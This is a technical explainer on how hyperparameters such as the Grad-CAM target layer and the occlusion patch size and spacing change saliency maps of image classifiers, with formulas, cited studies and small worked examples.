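# How the Choice of Layer and Perturbation Spacing Changes Saliency Maps

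## How saliency maps are made and which settings they need

A saliency map is a heatmap that scores each part of an input by its influence on a model's output. Researchers mostly make them for neural networks that classify images. If a network labels a photograph "tennis ball", for example, the map is laid over the photograph to show which pixels the label depended on. Papers also call these maps attribution maps or explanations. Every method for making them has settings (hyperparameters) that the user must choose because the model does not determine them.

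Changing one setting can change a saliency map even when the photograph, the network and the prediction stay the same. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) made twelve maps for one photograph that ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, had labelled "match stick" with a probability of 0.535. They ran each of four methods three times, changing one setting and leaving the rest at their defaults, and all twelve maps differ. One method covers a square patch of the image at a time and records how far the probability moves. Its map has a small red blob over the flame when the patch is small, and the blob grows when the patch is larger.

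Anyone who has only the second map could conclude that the network draws on a wide area around the flame, when part of that width comes from the patch. A reader who knows the patch size can allow for this. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (Tětková, Dreier and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect in a different image. It prints two visibly different maps of the same cereal grain, made with the same network and method but with the image cut into segments in two ways.

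### Layers, feature maps and gradients

Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional. A convolutional layer has a set of small filters, often three cells by three. Each filter slides over the layer's input, and at each position it multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights and writes the sum of the products into a grid. This grid is called a feature map, and it contains the activations that one channel of the layer produces for an input. A layer with 512 filters produces 512 feature maps of equal size. A filter that responds to vertical edges produces high values in its feature map wherever the image has a vertical edge.

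Each layer works on the feature maps of the layer before it. With three by three filters, a cell in the first layer depends on three by three pixels, and a cell in the second depends on five by five. The region of the input that can affect a cell is called its receptive field, and it grows with depth. The grids shrink with depth, because most networks keep only one value from each small block of cells or move their filters more than one cell at a time. For the usual input of 224 by 224 pixels, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) gives 56 by 56 cells as an example of a shallow feature map and 14 by 14 or 7 by 7 for deep ones. In a grid seven cells wide, neighboring cells are 32 pixels apart in the input. Shallow feature maps record edges and textures, while deep ones respond to patterns closer to the label, such as parts of objects.

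The other ingredient is the gradient. For a given image and label, the network outputs a single score. The gradient of that score with respect to a pixel, or to a cell in a feature map, is the rate at which the score would change if that value rose slightly and the others stayed the same. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes the gradients for every pixel in a single backward pass.

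### Input gradient, Grad-CAM and occlusion

The simplest saliency map is the input gradient, which shows the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel as an image. It takes little compute and has full resolution, but it is noisy. Bansal and colleagues describe two other ways it can mislead. First, where the score has levelled off, a pixel's gradient is close to zero even if the pixel matters a great deal. Second, common activation functions have a kink, so the gradient can jump when the input barely changes.

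The input gradient method requires two choices. The first is whether to take the gradient of the raw score from the last layer or of the probability computed from that score. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, has students compute both maps and explain the result with the chain rule. For a network with a single yes-or-no output, the two maps are proportional, so they look alike once scaled. With many labels, the gradient of the probability also includes the gradients of the other labels' scores, so the pattern can change. Bansal and colleagues write the gradient of the probability in the body of their paper and the gradient of the raw score in its supplement. The second choice is how to merge the three gradient values at each pixel of a colour image, one for each colour channel. Tětková and colleagues list four ways to do this, two of which discard the sign and therefore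 the difference between evidence for a label and evidence against it.

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, stops the backward pass partway down the network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) set out the procedure in *Grad-CAM*. The user picks a target layer, whose feature maps and gradients will make up the saliency map. The network processes the image once to produce that layer's feature maps and the raw score for the chosen label. A backward pass from the score then gives a gradient for every cell of every feature map. Grad-CAM averages these gradients over each feature map to get that feature map's weight, which is large and positive if higher activations there would raise the score. It multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell and sets negative totals to zero. Last, it stretches the resulting grid to the size of the image.

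Before it is stretched, the map has the same resolution as the target layer. *Remembering for the Right Reasons* (2020) lists the sizes for standard implementations as 13 by 13 cells for the older network AlexNet and 7 by 7 for ResNet-18. Much of the soft, rounded shape of the hot spots in a printed Grad-CAM image therefore comes from interpolation between a few dozen numbers.

Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer, reasoning that deeper layers hold higher-level content but the fully connected layers that follow lose the spatial arrangement, so this layer should offer the best compromise. They also wrote that the technique could visualise any activation in a deep network. Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence, often have no late convolutional layer to choose. For these networks, *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently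 Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) follows the common practice of using a normalisation layer in the last block and rearranging the sequence into a grid.

Occlusion, which Bansal and colleagues call Sliding Patch, requires no access to the network's interior. The user chooses a patch size, a spacing (stride) between neighbouring positions, and a fill value to replace the covered pixels. A program covers one corner of the image, runs the classifier, and subtracts the new score from the original one. It then moves the patch along by the stride and repeats the process until it has crossed the whole image. The differences form a grid, which the program again stretches to full size. A positive difference means that the score fell when the region was covered, so the region counts as evidence for the label. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that a region may contain something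 that belongs to a different label if covering it raises the score.

Neighbouring patches overlap if the spacing is smaller than the patch width. In *AttributionLab* (2023), a study with artificial images, the patch is five pixels wide and moves three pixels at a time, so neighbouring patches overlap by two pixels. Smaller spacing gives a finer map but requires more runs of the network. *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications* (2019), which uses a method related to occlusion, describes a "sawtooth" pattern in the map when the spacing is too large.

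No fill value is neutral for every input. A black patch removes much more from a snowfield than from a night scene. The problem is more obvious outside photography. Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz (2023), in *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)*, worked with sensor readings from simulated aircraft engines, which have no obvious equivalent of grey. For the methods that disturb segments of the signal, they tried zeros, ones, the segment's own mean and two kinds of random noise.

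Three more methods appear often in the literature. SmoothGrad makes many copies of the image with random noise added and averages their input gradients. LIME cuts the image into segments of similar pixels, greys out random subsets of them and fits a linear model that gives each segment a weight. RISE covers the image with many random masks and averages the masks, weighting each by the network's score for what remains visible.

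### The settings of each method

| Method | Settings the user must fix |
|---|---|
| Input gradient | Raw score or probability; way of merging colour channels |
| Grad-CAM | Target layer |
| Occlusion | Patch size; spacing; fill value |
| SmoothGrad | Number of noisy samples; strength of the noise; random seed |
| LIME | Way of segmenting the image and number of segments; number of samples; fill value; random seed |
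| RISE | Number of masks; size of masks; random seed |

The random seed is the number that starts a program's random generator. It is unrelated to the image or the model, but runs with different seeds draw different noise or masks. The three LIME maps in the match-stick example were made with settings that differ only in the seed. Using more samples should reduce this variation but requires more computation. It does not remove the influence of patch size or target layer, because these settings determine what quantity the method computes.

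Published settings vary widely. Selvaraju and colleagues tried six occlusion patch sizes, from 10 to 90 pixels, and judged 35 a good trade-off between sharpness and smoothness. Bansal and colleagues varied the patch size from 5 to 53 pixels and kept the spacing at 3. For RISE, *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) tested between 500 and 3,000 masks.

### Comparing two maps

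To measure the effect of a setting, a researcher changes it and measures how much the new map differs from the old one. Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, measures how closely the two maps agree on the order of the pixels from highest to lowest score. It is 1 when the orders are the same, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Multiplying every score in a map by ten doesn't change the correlation, because it depends only on the order.

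The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two maps as images. It moves a small window over both maps, compares the average value, the contrast, and how the values vary together within the window, then averages the results over all positions. Identical maps score 1. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a survey of the properties researchers want from explanations, calls SSIM a common choice for images. Unlike rank correlation, SSIM depends on the scale of the values, so Bansal and colleagues divided most of their maps by the largest absolute value before comparing them.

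The similarity score below which two maps count as different is a matter of convention. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) uses a strict threshold, an SSIM of 0.99, because it was meant to detect whether a map changes at all when a layer's trained weights are replaced with random ones. A study of whether two maps would lead a doctor to different conclusions would need a different threshold, and perhaps a different measure.

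Similarity measures can also mislead. Alongside rank correlation and SSIM, Bansal and colleagues used a third measure that compares the directions of edges in the two maps. For LIME, this measure was high even where the maps otherwise disagreed. They attributed this to LIME's segments, whose outlines are the same in every LIME map of an image, whatever the weights inside them. Similarity also doesn't imply that either map is right. The same study compared maps from an ordinary classifier with the input gradients of a different one, trained to resist small malicious changes to its input. The average similarity was 0.239 for plain gradients, but 0.377 when the ordinary classifier's map came from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that lets only positive signals through, even though the networks were the same.

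Selvaraju and colleagues used rank correlation to test faithfulness, the degree to which a map reflects what the model uses. They took occlusion maps as the reference and found an average correlation of 0.254 for Grad-CAM over 2,510 images, compared with 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. This supports ranking Grad-CAM above Guided Backpropagation, though both correlations are weak. The occlusion maps also depend on patch size, spacing and fill value, so different choices would have produced a different reference.

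### Scoring a single map

Other measures grade a single map. Localisation scores measure how well the highlighted area matches a known object or region. In the crudest version, the pointing game, an image is a hit if the map's highest point falls inside the object's outline, and the score is the share of hits. Another version draws a box around the highlighted area and compares it with a box drawn by a person. To draw the first box, Selvaraju and colleagues kept only cells above 15% of the map's maximum and boxed the largest connected piece, so the threshold is another setting.

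*PnPXAI* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a software package that selects and tunes explanation methods, uses two finer measures. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the map's total score that lies inside the outline. Relevance rank accuracy is the extent to which the highest-scoring pixels lie inside it. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* still used relevance rank accuracy in 2026.

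All localisation scores assume that the model bases its answer on the object. Often it does, but the assumption fails in the cases where people most want an explanation. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on images from a search engine, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. Those maps would have received a low localisation score if the target had been the white coat and stethoscope. Yet they appear to have correctly shown what the network relied on, since accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90% after the researchers balanced the training images.

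Even a careful outline involves a guess about what the model uses. Kim and colleagues tested maps for a network that detects liver tumours in CT scans. They counted healthy liver tissue as a correct place to highlight along with the tumour, because the network might recognise a tumour by the shape of the tissue around it. Grain diseases pose a similar problem, since for some infections an expert can say only that the whole grain looks unhealthy. Tětková and colleagues therefore limited their comparison to images whose annotation was obvious to the annotator, 173 for one defect and 145 for another.

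Insertion and deletion scores do not require outlines. For deletion, a program blanks out pixels from most to least salient and tracks the model's output. A steep fall indicates a better map. Insertion starts from a blank image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a steep rise indicates a better map. The score is usually the area under the resulting curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

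These two are more closely tied to the model because they measure how its output changes, but they still don't directly show what it uses. Halfway through a deletion run, the network is processing a photograph with many pixels removed, unlike anything in its ordinary training data, and some of the drop in output may come from the missing pixels themselves. Someone also has to choose the fill value, and Tětková and colleagues point to further decisions, such as whether to remove the most or the least important pixels first and how to turn the curve into one number. Occlusion maps and deletion scores both rely on covering part of the image and measuring the change in output, so a good deletion score is a less independent check on an occlusion map than it looks.

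A map's score can also change when the map barely does. In tests by Bansal and colleagues, changing the patch size by one pixel left the SSIM between maps close to 1 but changed the localisation score by about a tenth of its average on the ordinary classifiers.

### Whether the target layer counts as a setting

The table above gives Grad-CAM one setting, though some researchers would give it none. In *NormGrad*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2019) apply Grad-CAM at five depths of the network VGG-16 and report that it produces significant maps only at the last two. The choice of layer therefore seems to matter, which makes it hard to accept their statement that Grad-CAM has no hyperparameters to tune and that its formula alone suffices to compute it. Bansal and colleagues make a similar claim. They sort attribution methods into exact and approximate ones, and write that the exact ones, which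 work from gradients, from feature maps or, like Grad-CAM, from both, have "no hyperparameters in principles".

Other researchers treat the layer as a setting to choose and report. *AttributionLab* lists Grad-CAM's layer, the sixth, among its hyperparameters, along with the patch and spacing for occlusion. *CAMERAS* (2021), a method built on the same components, takes the layer as an explicit input, and the paper's main experiments use the last convolutional layer throughout. Solís-Martín and colleagues computed Grad-CAM at every convolutional layer of their engine model to find which worked best. Recent descriptions mostly take a middle position. *An approach based on class activation maps* (2025) describes the target layer as "usually (but not necessarily)" the final convolutional one, and *Combi-CAM* (2026) states that Grad-CAM works at any convolutional layer but that people typically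 apply it only at the last.

Grad-CAM's layer can be considered a setting because the formula works with any convolutional layer, and nothing in the trained network singles one out. Using the last convolutional layer is a convention that supplies a default, like SmoothGrad's customary 50 samples, and a setting with a default is still a setting. Much of the disagreement about this is over words. If "Grad-CAM" means Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer, the user has no layer to choose. The layer also differs from noise levels and sample counts in that it isn't a number on a scale. With transformers, the convention isn't enough by itself, because users have to decide what stands in for the last convolutional layer.

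This reference therefore counts the target layer as a setting. Bansal and colleagues did not include Grad-CAM among the seven methods they tested because they classed it as having no hyperparameters, so their sensitivity figures don't show the effect of layer choice.

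## What the mathematics of Grad-CAM implies for the choice of layer

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation*, write the Grad-CAM procedure described above for an arbitrary convolutional layer $l$ in two steps. The first step gives each channel $k$ of that layer a single weight:

$$w_k^{l} = \frac{1}{Z_l}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ij}^{k,l}}$$

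Here $y$ is the network's raw score for the chosen label, and $A_{ij}^{k,l}$ is the activation at position $(i,j)$ in the channel's feature map. The fraction after the sums is the gradient of the score with respect to that one activation. $Z_l$ is the number of cells in the feature map, so the weight is the average gradient over the whole map. The second step combines the feature maps:

$$M_{ij}^{l} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k^{l}\,A_{ij}^{k,l}\Big)$$

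$M^{l}$ is the saliency map at the layer's own resolution. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues included it to show only evidence for the label. Without it, their localisation error on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rose from about 60% to 75%.

Grad-CAM's last step is to upsample the map to the size of the image, usually by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a distance-weighted average of the four nearest cells. Programs also rescale the values to run from 0 to 1. This hides how strong the evidence was, because a map whose largest value is tiny ends up looking as intense as any other.

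*Interpretability methods*, the documentation of the TorchCAM software library, describes a class activation map as relative to the layer where the user computes it, since $l$ appears in every term.

### Resolution and position

ResNet-50 processes an image in four stages, and each stage after the first halves the width and height of the feature maps. For an input 224 pixels wide, the four stages produce feature maps 56, 28, 14 and 7 cells wide.

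| Stage | Cells per side | Cells in the map | Pixels per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 3,136 | 4 × 4 |
| 2 | 28 | 784 | 8 × 8 |
| 3 | 14 | 196 | 16 × 16 |
| 4 | 7 | 49 | 32 × 32 |

A ball 32 pixels across fills at most one cell of the last map, but an 8-by-8 block of cells in the first. Coarse grids are worst for thin objects. Selvaraju and colleagues used 14-by-14 Grad-CAM maps to help train a network that outlines objects, and the network missed some bicycles, perhaps because the grid was too coarse for their thin shapes.

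The early maps are finer, but their channels respond to simpler things. In a photograph of a dog in front of a fence, a first-stage channel that responds to vertical edges has high values along both the dog's legs and the fence posts. If the later layers use the leg edges as evidence for "dog" and the channel's average gradient is positive, Grad-CAM multiplies the whole feature map by that one weight and highlights the posts along with the legs. A channel in the last stage might respond to a dog's muzzle instead. Its feature map is close to zero over the fence, so a single weight highlights little there. This is consistent with Selvaraju and colleagues' finding that localisation in VGG-16 and AlexNet grew worse as they moved to shallower layers.

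A cell also depends on more of the image than the pixels-per-cell column shows. Based on the filter sizes and strides of each layer, a cell at the end of ResNet-50's first stage has a receptive field of 35 by 35 pixels, although it covers only 4 by 4 when the map is stretched over the photograph. In the last stage, the receptive field is wider than the photograph. A cell can therefore be hot because of something outside the square it covers. Interpolation also spreads the value of a single hot cell towards the centres of its neighbours.

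### The part of the network that a map explains

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, describe the choice of target layer as a cut through the network. They write the full network as two functions applied in turn:

$$f_{\text{full}}(x) = f_{\text{explain}}\big(f_{\text{pre}}(x)\big)$$

The first function, $f_{\text{pre}}$, contains every layer up to and including the target layer, and the explanation method treats it as preprocessing. The second, $f_{\text{explain}}$, contains the rest. A saliency map at the target layer scores the inputs of $f_{\text{explain}}$, which are activations, and does not show how the network computed them from pixels. For the input gradient, $f_{\text{pre}}$ is the identity, so the method has to explain the whole network.

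When the target is the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, $f_{\text{explain}}$ only averages each feature map to one number and passes the averages through one fully connected layer. The map shows where the network found the muzzle-like and leg-like patterns that counted towards "dog", but not why it found them there. When the target is the end of the first stage, $f_{\text{explain}}$ contains most of the network, and the map shows which edges and textures the remaining layers relied on.

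Two Grad-CAM maps from different layers of one network can disagree without either being wrong, because they describe different functions with different inputs. This disagreement becomes a problem when someone overlays both maps on the photograph and reads each as "where the network looked".

It also makes comparisons between methods uneven. Researchers commonly compare Grad-CAM at the last layer with gradients taken at the pixels, but Rao and colleagues consider explaining the last part of a network much easier than explaining all of it. Their benchmark therefore applies every method at the same layers.

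The choice of target layer also affects accuracy. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the channel weight as a partial linearisation of the network after the target layer, meaning that it approximates everything downstream by a weighted sum. If only one linear layer follows, no approximation is needed. Moving the target layer further back means that a single weight per channel must approximate more nonlinear layers.

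### What averaging the gradients loses

In an example constructed for this report, a layer has one channel with two cells, $a$ and $b$, both with activation 1, and the rest of the network computes the score as $2a - b$. The gradients are 2 for $a$ and −1 for $b$, so their mean is 0.5. Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by this mean and gives [0.5, 0.5], which makes the two cells look equally important.

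$a$ and $b$ have opposite effects on the score. If $b$ fell to zero, the score would rise from 1 to 2, yet Grad-CAM marks $b$ as evidence for the label. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient gives [2, −1], which has the right signs and sizes. Averaging can also erase evidence. If the score were $a - 2b$, the mean gradient would be −0.5, both products would be negative, and the ReLU would leave an empty map even though $a$ raises the score.

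Draelos and Carin (2020) identified this limitation in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. They point out that each channel's contribution to a Grad-CAM map must have the same relative magnitudes as the channel's feature map, with the signs either all the same or all reversed. The gradients may indicate that the value should be larger in one corner and change sign in another, but Grad-CAM cannot make either change because it multiplies the whole feature map by a single number.

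Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) prove a related result in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* for a small untrained network with one convolutional layer, a pooling step and one linear layer. They set the linear layer's connections to the lower half of the feature maps to zero, so the lower half of the image cannot influence the score, apart from some effects at the border. They draw the filters and the remaining weights at random from a normal distribution. With more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is still positive at every cell in the lower half whose image patch is not completely black. Their lower bound on this value grows with the brightness of the patch and, when there are many filters, roughly with the square root of the number of filters.

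Heat appears in the lower half because the gradients of the upper half determine each channel's average, and Grad-CAM applies that average to both halves. The random weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so the totals in the lower half would average out to zero if the ReLU did not remove the negative totals. The paper acknowledges that a theorem about random weights doesn't settle what happens after training, but in its experiments, a trained network also produced heat in the unseen region.

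### Where HiResCAM is exact

Draelos and Carin's method, HiResCAM, leaves out the averaging. It multiplies every activation by its own gradient and then adds the products over the channels:

$$M_{ij}^{\text{HiRes}} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ij}^{k}}\,A_{ij}^{k}$$

The ReLU, rescaling and upsampling follow as before. How much this changes depends on what comes after the target layer.

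Some networks average each feature map of the last convolutional layer to one number (global average pooling) and then apply one fully connected layer. Raising an activation by a given amount raises the average equally, whichever cell it is in. The gradient is therefore identical in every cell of a feature map, so averaging the gradients changes nothing, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map at this layer. CAM, the older method that Grad-CAM generalises, takes its weights directly from the fully connected layer. Its values differ only by a constant factor, so it also gives the same map after rescaling. Draelos and Carin list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets among the networks with this design. For a standard ResNet-50, the objection to averaging therefore does not apply at the last convolutional layer, but it does apply at any earlier layer where the gradients differ between cells.

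Other networks skip the pooling and feed all the activations of the last convolutional layer into one fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for every cell of every channel. The score is then the sum of the activations times their weights, plus a constant. Each gradient equals the corresponding weight, so HiResCAM's products are the terms of that sum, grouped by position. Before the ReLU, the values in the map add up to the score minus the constant. This gives the guarantee in Draelos and Carin's paper that, for such a network, HiResCAM at the last convolutional layer highlights exactly the locations that raise the score. Grad-CAM has no such guarantee because it replaces all of a channel's weights with their mean.

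The proof holds only if the score is linear in the target layer's activations. With several fully connected layers, or with an earlier target layer, there are usually ReLUs between the target layer and the score, so the gradient changes with the activations. The gradient then describes only the effect of small changes around the current values. Another example, constructed for this report, is a score of $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a)$, which rises with $a$ until $a$ reaches 1 and is flat after that. At $a = 2$ the gradient is zero, so HiResCAM and Grad-CAM both give the cell a value of zero, even though the score would drop from 1 to 0 if the activation fell to zero. Bansal and colleagues describe the same weakness in the input gradient.

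Draelos and Carin wrote in 2020 that, to the best of their knowledge, no gradient-based method could guarantee, for every architecture and layer, explanations that were both specific to the label and limited to the locations the model used. VGG-16 ends in three fully connected layers, so the proof does not cover even its last convolutional layer. A user who chooses an earlier layer of ResNet-50 to get a finer map also loses the guarantee. When the target is the input image, HiResCAM becomes an older method called Gradient × Input, whose maps are noisy and in practice differ little between labels.

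To measure how Grad-CAM and HiResCAM differ, Draelos and Carin built versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without global average pooling, since their maps would otherwise have matched. They showed crowd workers pairs of maps from the modified ResNet-34 for 250 combinations of image and label. For most labels, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlighted area to be larger. For dogs, they chose Grad-CAM 71% of the time and HiResCAM 14%, but for potted plants they chose Grad-CAM 22% of the time and HiResCAM 68%.

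Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly better with the outlines of the objects. Its overlap, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area, was 31.8% against 29.1% for HiResCAM on the ResNet-34 version, and 29.4% against 28.9% on the other network. HiResCAM is provably more faithful on these networks, so a researcher who chose the method with the higher overlap would have chosen the wrong one for explaining the model. Draelos and Carin argue that overlap with an object should never be used to test whether an explanation is correct.

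In medicine, the difference could mislead a reader about which organ the model used. The paper shows two lung findings that a network predicted from chest CT scans. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall and the heart. These two examples can't show how often this happens.

Where HiResCAM is exact, it is exact about cells of the target layer, which can be far from exact about pixels. In their experiments, Taimeskhanov and colleagues used a trained version of VGG-16 whose last feature maps have 14 rows, with no connections from the lowest nine rows to the classifier. HiResCAM correctly gives those nine rows a value of zero, and after upsampling its map is blank over the bottom 61% of the image. But the receptive fields of the upper five rows extend far down the image, so only the bottom 24% of the pixels have no influence on the output. Pixels in the band between,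 more than a third of the image, can change the score, but the map can never highlight them, and any heat they cause appears higher up.

### LayerCAM's answer for shallow layers

HiResCAM's authors recommend staying at the last convolutional layer. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, wanted usable maps from the earlier ones, because the last layer locates objects too coarsely for tasks such as tracing their outlines. LayerCAM gives each position its own weight, as HiResCAM does, but sets negative gradients to zero first:

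$$M_{ij}^{\text{Layer}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ij}^{k}}\Big)A_{ij}^{k}\Big)$$

With LayerCAM, the edge channel in the photograph of the dog and the fence can have a positive weight on the legs and a weight of zero on the posts. An edge filter produces the same activations whatever label the user asks about, but the gradient depends on the label because it has passed back through all the later layers. In a shallow layer, the gradient is the only source of information about which edges belong to the dog. LayerCAM keeps this information, most of which Grad-CAM loses by averaging the gradient across positions.

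Because LayerCAM drops negative gradients, it can highlight a cell that lowers the score. Suppose two channels both have activation 1 in the same cell, with gradients of 2 and −3. HiResCAM adds the products to get −1, which the ReLU turns into zero. LayerCAM gives the cell a value of 2. If one fully connected layer follows, the cell lowers the score by 1 but LayerCAM still shows it as evidence for the label, so LayerCAM does not have HiResCAM's guarantee. Jiang and colleagues evaluated their maps by how well they locate and outline objects, which suits their purpose but does not test faithfulness.

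Gradients at shallow layers are also noisier. After passing back through many layers, they can vary almost like white noise from one position to the next, a problem called shattered gradients. Grad-CAM's averaging smooths out some of this noise along with the useful differences between positions, whereas LayerCAM passes the noise into the map. *Relevance-CAM* (Lee, 2021) replaces gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation, which redistributes the output score backwards one layer at a time, and reports that even shallow layers then yield label-specific information. Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023) instead use the relationship between adjacent layers of different resolution to produce a finer map.

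Dong and colleagues keep Grad-CAM's single weight per channel but discard all negative gradients and the smaller positive ones before averaging. The user must set the cut-off percentile, which Dong and colleagues suggest choosing based on results on the training or validation images.

Jiang and colleagues then merged the maps from several layers to combine the rough position from deep layers with the detail from shallow ones. The user still has to choose which layers to include and how much weight to give each. Dong and colleagues found that, with plain Grad-CAM, the sum of the maps from all five stages of VGG-16 matched object outlines less well than the map from the last stage alone.

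## What the arithmetic of occlusion implies for patch size and spacing

An occlusion map depends on the patch size $p$, the spacing $s$ and the fill value $b$, and has no target layer. The method goes back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), which used a grey square as the patch and measured the probability of the correct label. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, that probability dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible.

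Let $f(x)$ be the network's output for the chosen label on an image $x$. The program makes a copy $x^{(u,v)}$ in which the fill value replaces a square $p$ pixels wide, with its top left corner at row $us$ and column $vs$. The whole numbers $u$ and $v$ count the steps down and across. The occlusion score of the square is the drop in output:

$$R_{u,v} = f(x) - f\big(x^{(u,v)}\big)$$

Where squares overlap, a pixel has several scores, and the usual way to combine them is to average:

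$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{|C_{ij}|}\sum_{(u,v)\in C_{ij}} R_{u,v}$$

$C_{ij}$ is the set of squares that cover pixel $(i,j)$, and $|C_{ij}|$ is the number of squares in that set. Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch, uses this rule. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (Chen, Yu and Muttaqi, 2026) uses the one-dimensional version on voltage recordings.

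Bansal and colleagues instead stretch the grid of scores to the size of the image. If done as described, this moves the scores. With a patch of 53 pixels and a spacing of 3 on a 224-pixel image, the centre of the first patch is 26 pixels from the edge, but its score appears about 2 pixels from the edge after stretching. Stretching also makes everything in the map about 29% wider. With a patch of 5 pixels, it adds only about 1%, so stretching alone makes the hot area slightly larger when the patch is larger. Selvaraju and colleagues pad the image with zeros, which produces a full-size map without stretching.

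The output $f$ can be the raw score or the probability, as with the input gradient. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, compared the two on a photograph of elephants, for which the network's top three labels were all kinds of elephant. The three labels' maps looked alike for the raw scores but differed for the probabilities, which showed that the network used the ears to distinguish between the labels.

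### What each setting controls

Patch size determines how much of the image is hidden in each run, while spacing determines which positions the program tries. If a user halves the spacing and keeps the patch size, the old measurements remain valid and new ones of the same kind fill the gaps between them. If the user changes the patch size, every position has to be measured again, because each run now hides a different amount of the image than before.

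According to comments in PyTorch's tutorial *Model Interpretability using Captum*, smaller spacing gives more detail but takes longer to run, while the patch should be large enough to change how the object looks. The tutorial uses a patch of 45 pixels and a spacing of 9.

Chen and colleagues also give separate reasons for their patch size and spacing. Each patch covers 64 samples, which is one cycle of the mains voltage in their recordings. A shorter patch would remove only part of a cycle, and the network might then react to the broken wave as well as to the missing disturbance. The spacing of 8 samples gives the map a time step of 2.5 milliseconds and keeps the number of runs moderate. Few photographs have a natural unit like the mains cycle, so image researchers have less basis for choosing a patch size.

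For a square image $N$ pixels wide, the number of runs is

$$\left(\left\lfloor \frac{N-p}{s} \right\rfloor + 1\right)^2$$

plus one run on the uncovered image. The half brackets mean rounding down. For a 224-pixel image and a 16-pixel patch, a spacing of 16 needs 196 runs, a spacing of 8 needs 729 and a spacing of 1 needs 43,681. Halving the spacing roughly quadruples the cost. Patch size matters much less: at a spacing of 8, a patch of 64 pixels still needs 441 runs. Bansal and colleagues give computation as their only reason for a spacing above 1.

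Because of the rounding, the formula gives 20 positions per side with the tutorial's settings on a 224-pixel image, and the last 8 rows and columns are never under a patch. Captum adds a final position, for 21 per side, and cuts the patch off at the edge. When the last patch is smaller than the others, it removes less evidence, so its score isn't quite comparable with theirs. Pixels near the border also lie under fewer patches, and a corner pixel has only one score to average. If the spacing is larger than the patch, the patches leave gaps throughout the image. For example, a patch of 8 pixels at a spacing of 16 covers only about a quarter of the image.

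### A strip of twelve pixels

Some choices of patch size and spacing can hide pixels that affect the output, as an example constructed for this report shows. A strip has 12 pixels, numbered from 0. The output is 1, and it falls to 0 only if a patch covers both pixel 5 and pixel 6. The two pixels are redundant, because either one is enough to keep the output at 1. A network that accepts either eye as proof of a face would behave the same way.

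The table gives the averaged map for four combinations of settings. All pixels left out of it have a value of zero.

| Patch | Spacing | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 | Pixel 7 | Pixel 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

With a patch of 2 and a spacing of 2, one patch covers pixels 4 and 5 and the next covers 6 and 7. Neither hides both 5 and 6, so the map is blank, and a reader could conclude that the network ignores the strip. With a spacing of 1, another patch covers pixels 5 and 6 together, and the map marks exactly that pair. A patch of 4 with a spacing of 4 also covers the pair, but the map marks pixels 4 and 7 just as strongly, although they have no effect on the output.

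The map in the first row is blank because the pair straddles a boundary between patches. If the strip's contents moved one pixel to the left or right, the pair would fall under a single patch and the map would show it with the same settings. This can happen whenever the spacing equals the patch size, since the patches then tile the image and no single patch fully hides anything that straddles a boundary. The occlusion function in DEEL-AI's Xplique library tiles the image by default, with a patch size and spacing of 3.

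Counting positions gives a simple condition. Away from the edges, some patch is certain to cover a feature $w$ pixels wide if

$$s \le p - w + 1$$

For the pair in the strip, $w$ is 2, so a patch of 2 needs a spacing of 1, while a patch of 4 can use any spacing up to 3. XAITK-Saliency's *SlidingWindowStack*, another library function, defaults to a patch of 50 and a spacing of 20. These settings will hide any feature up to 31 pixels wide, wherever it lies.

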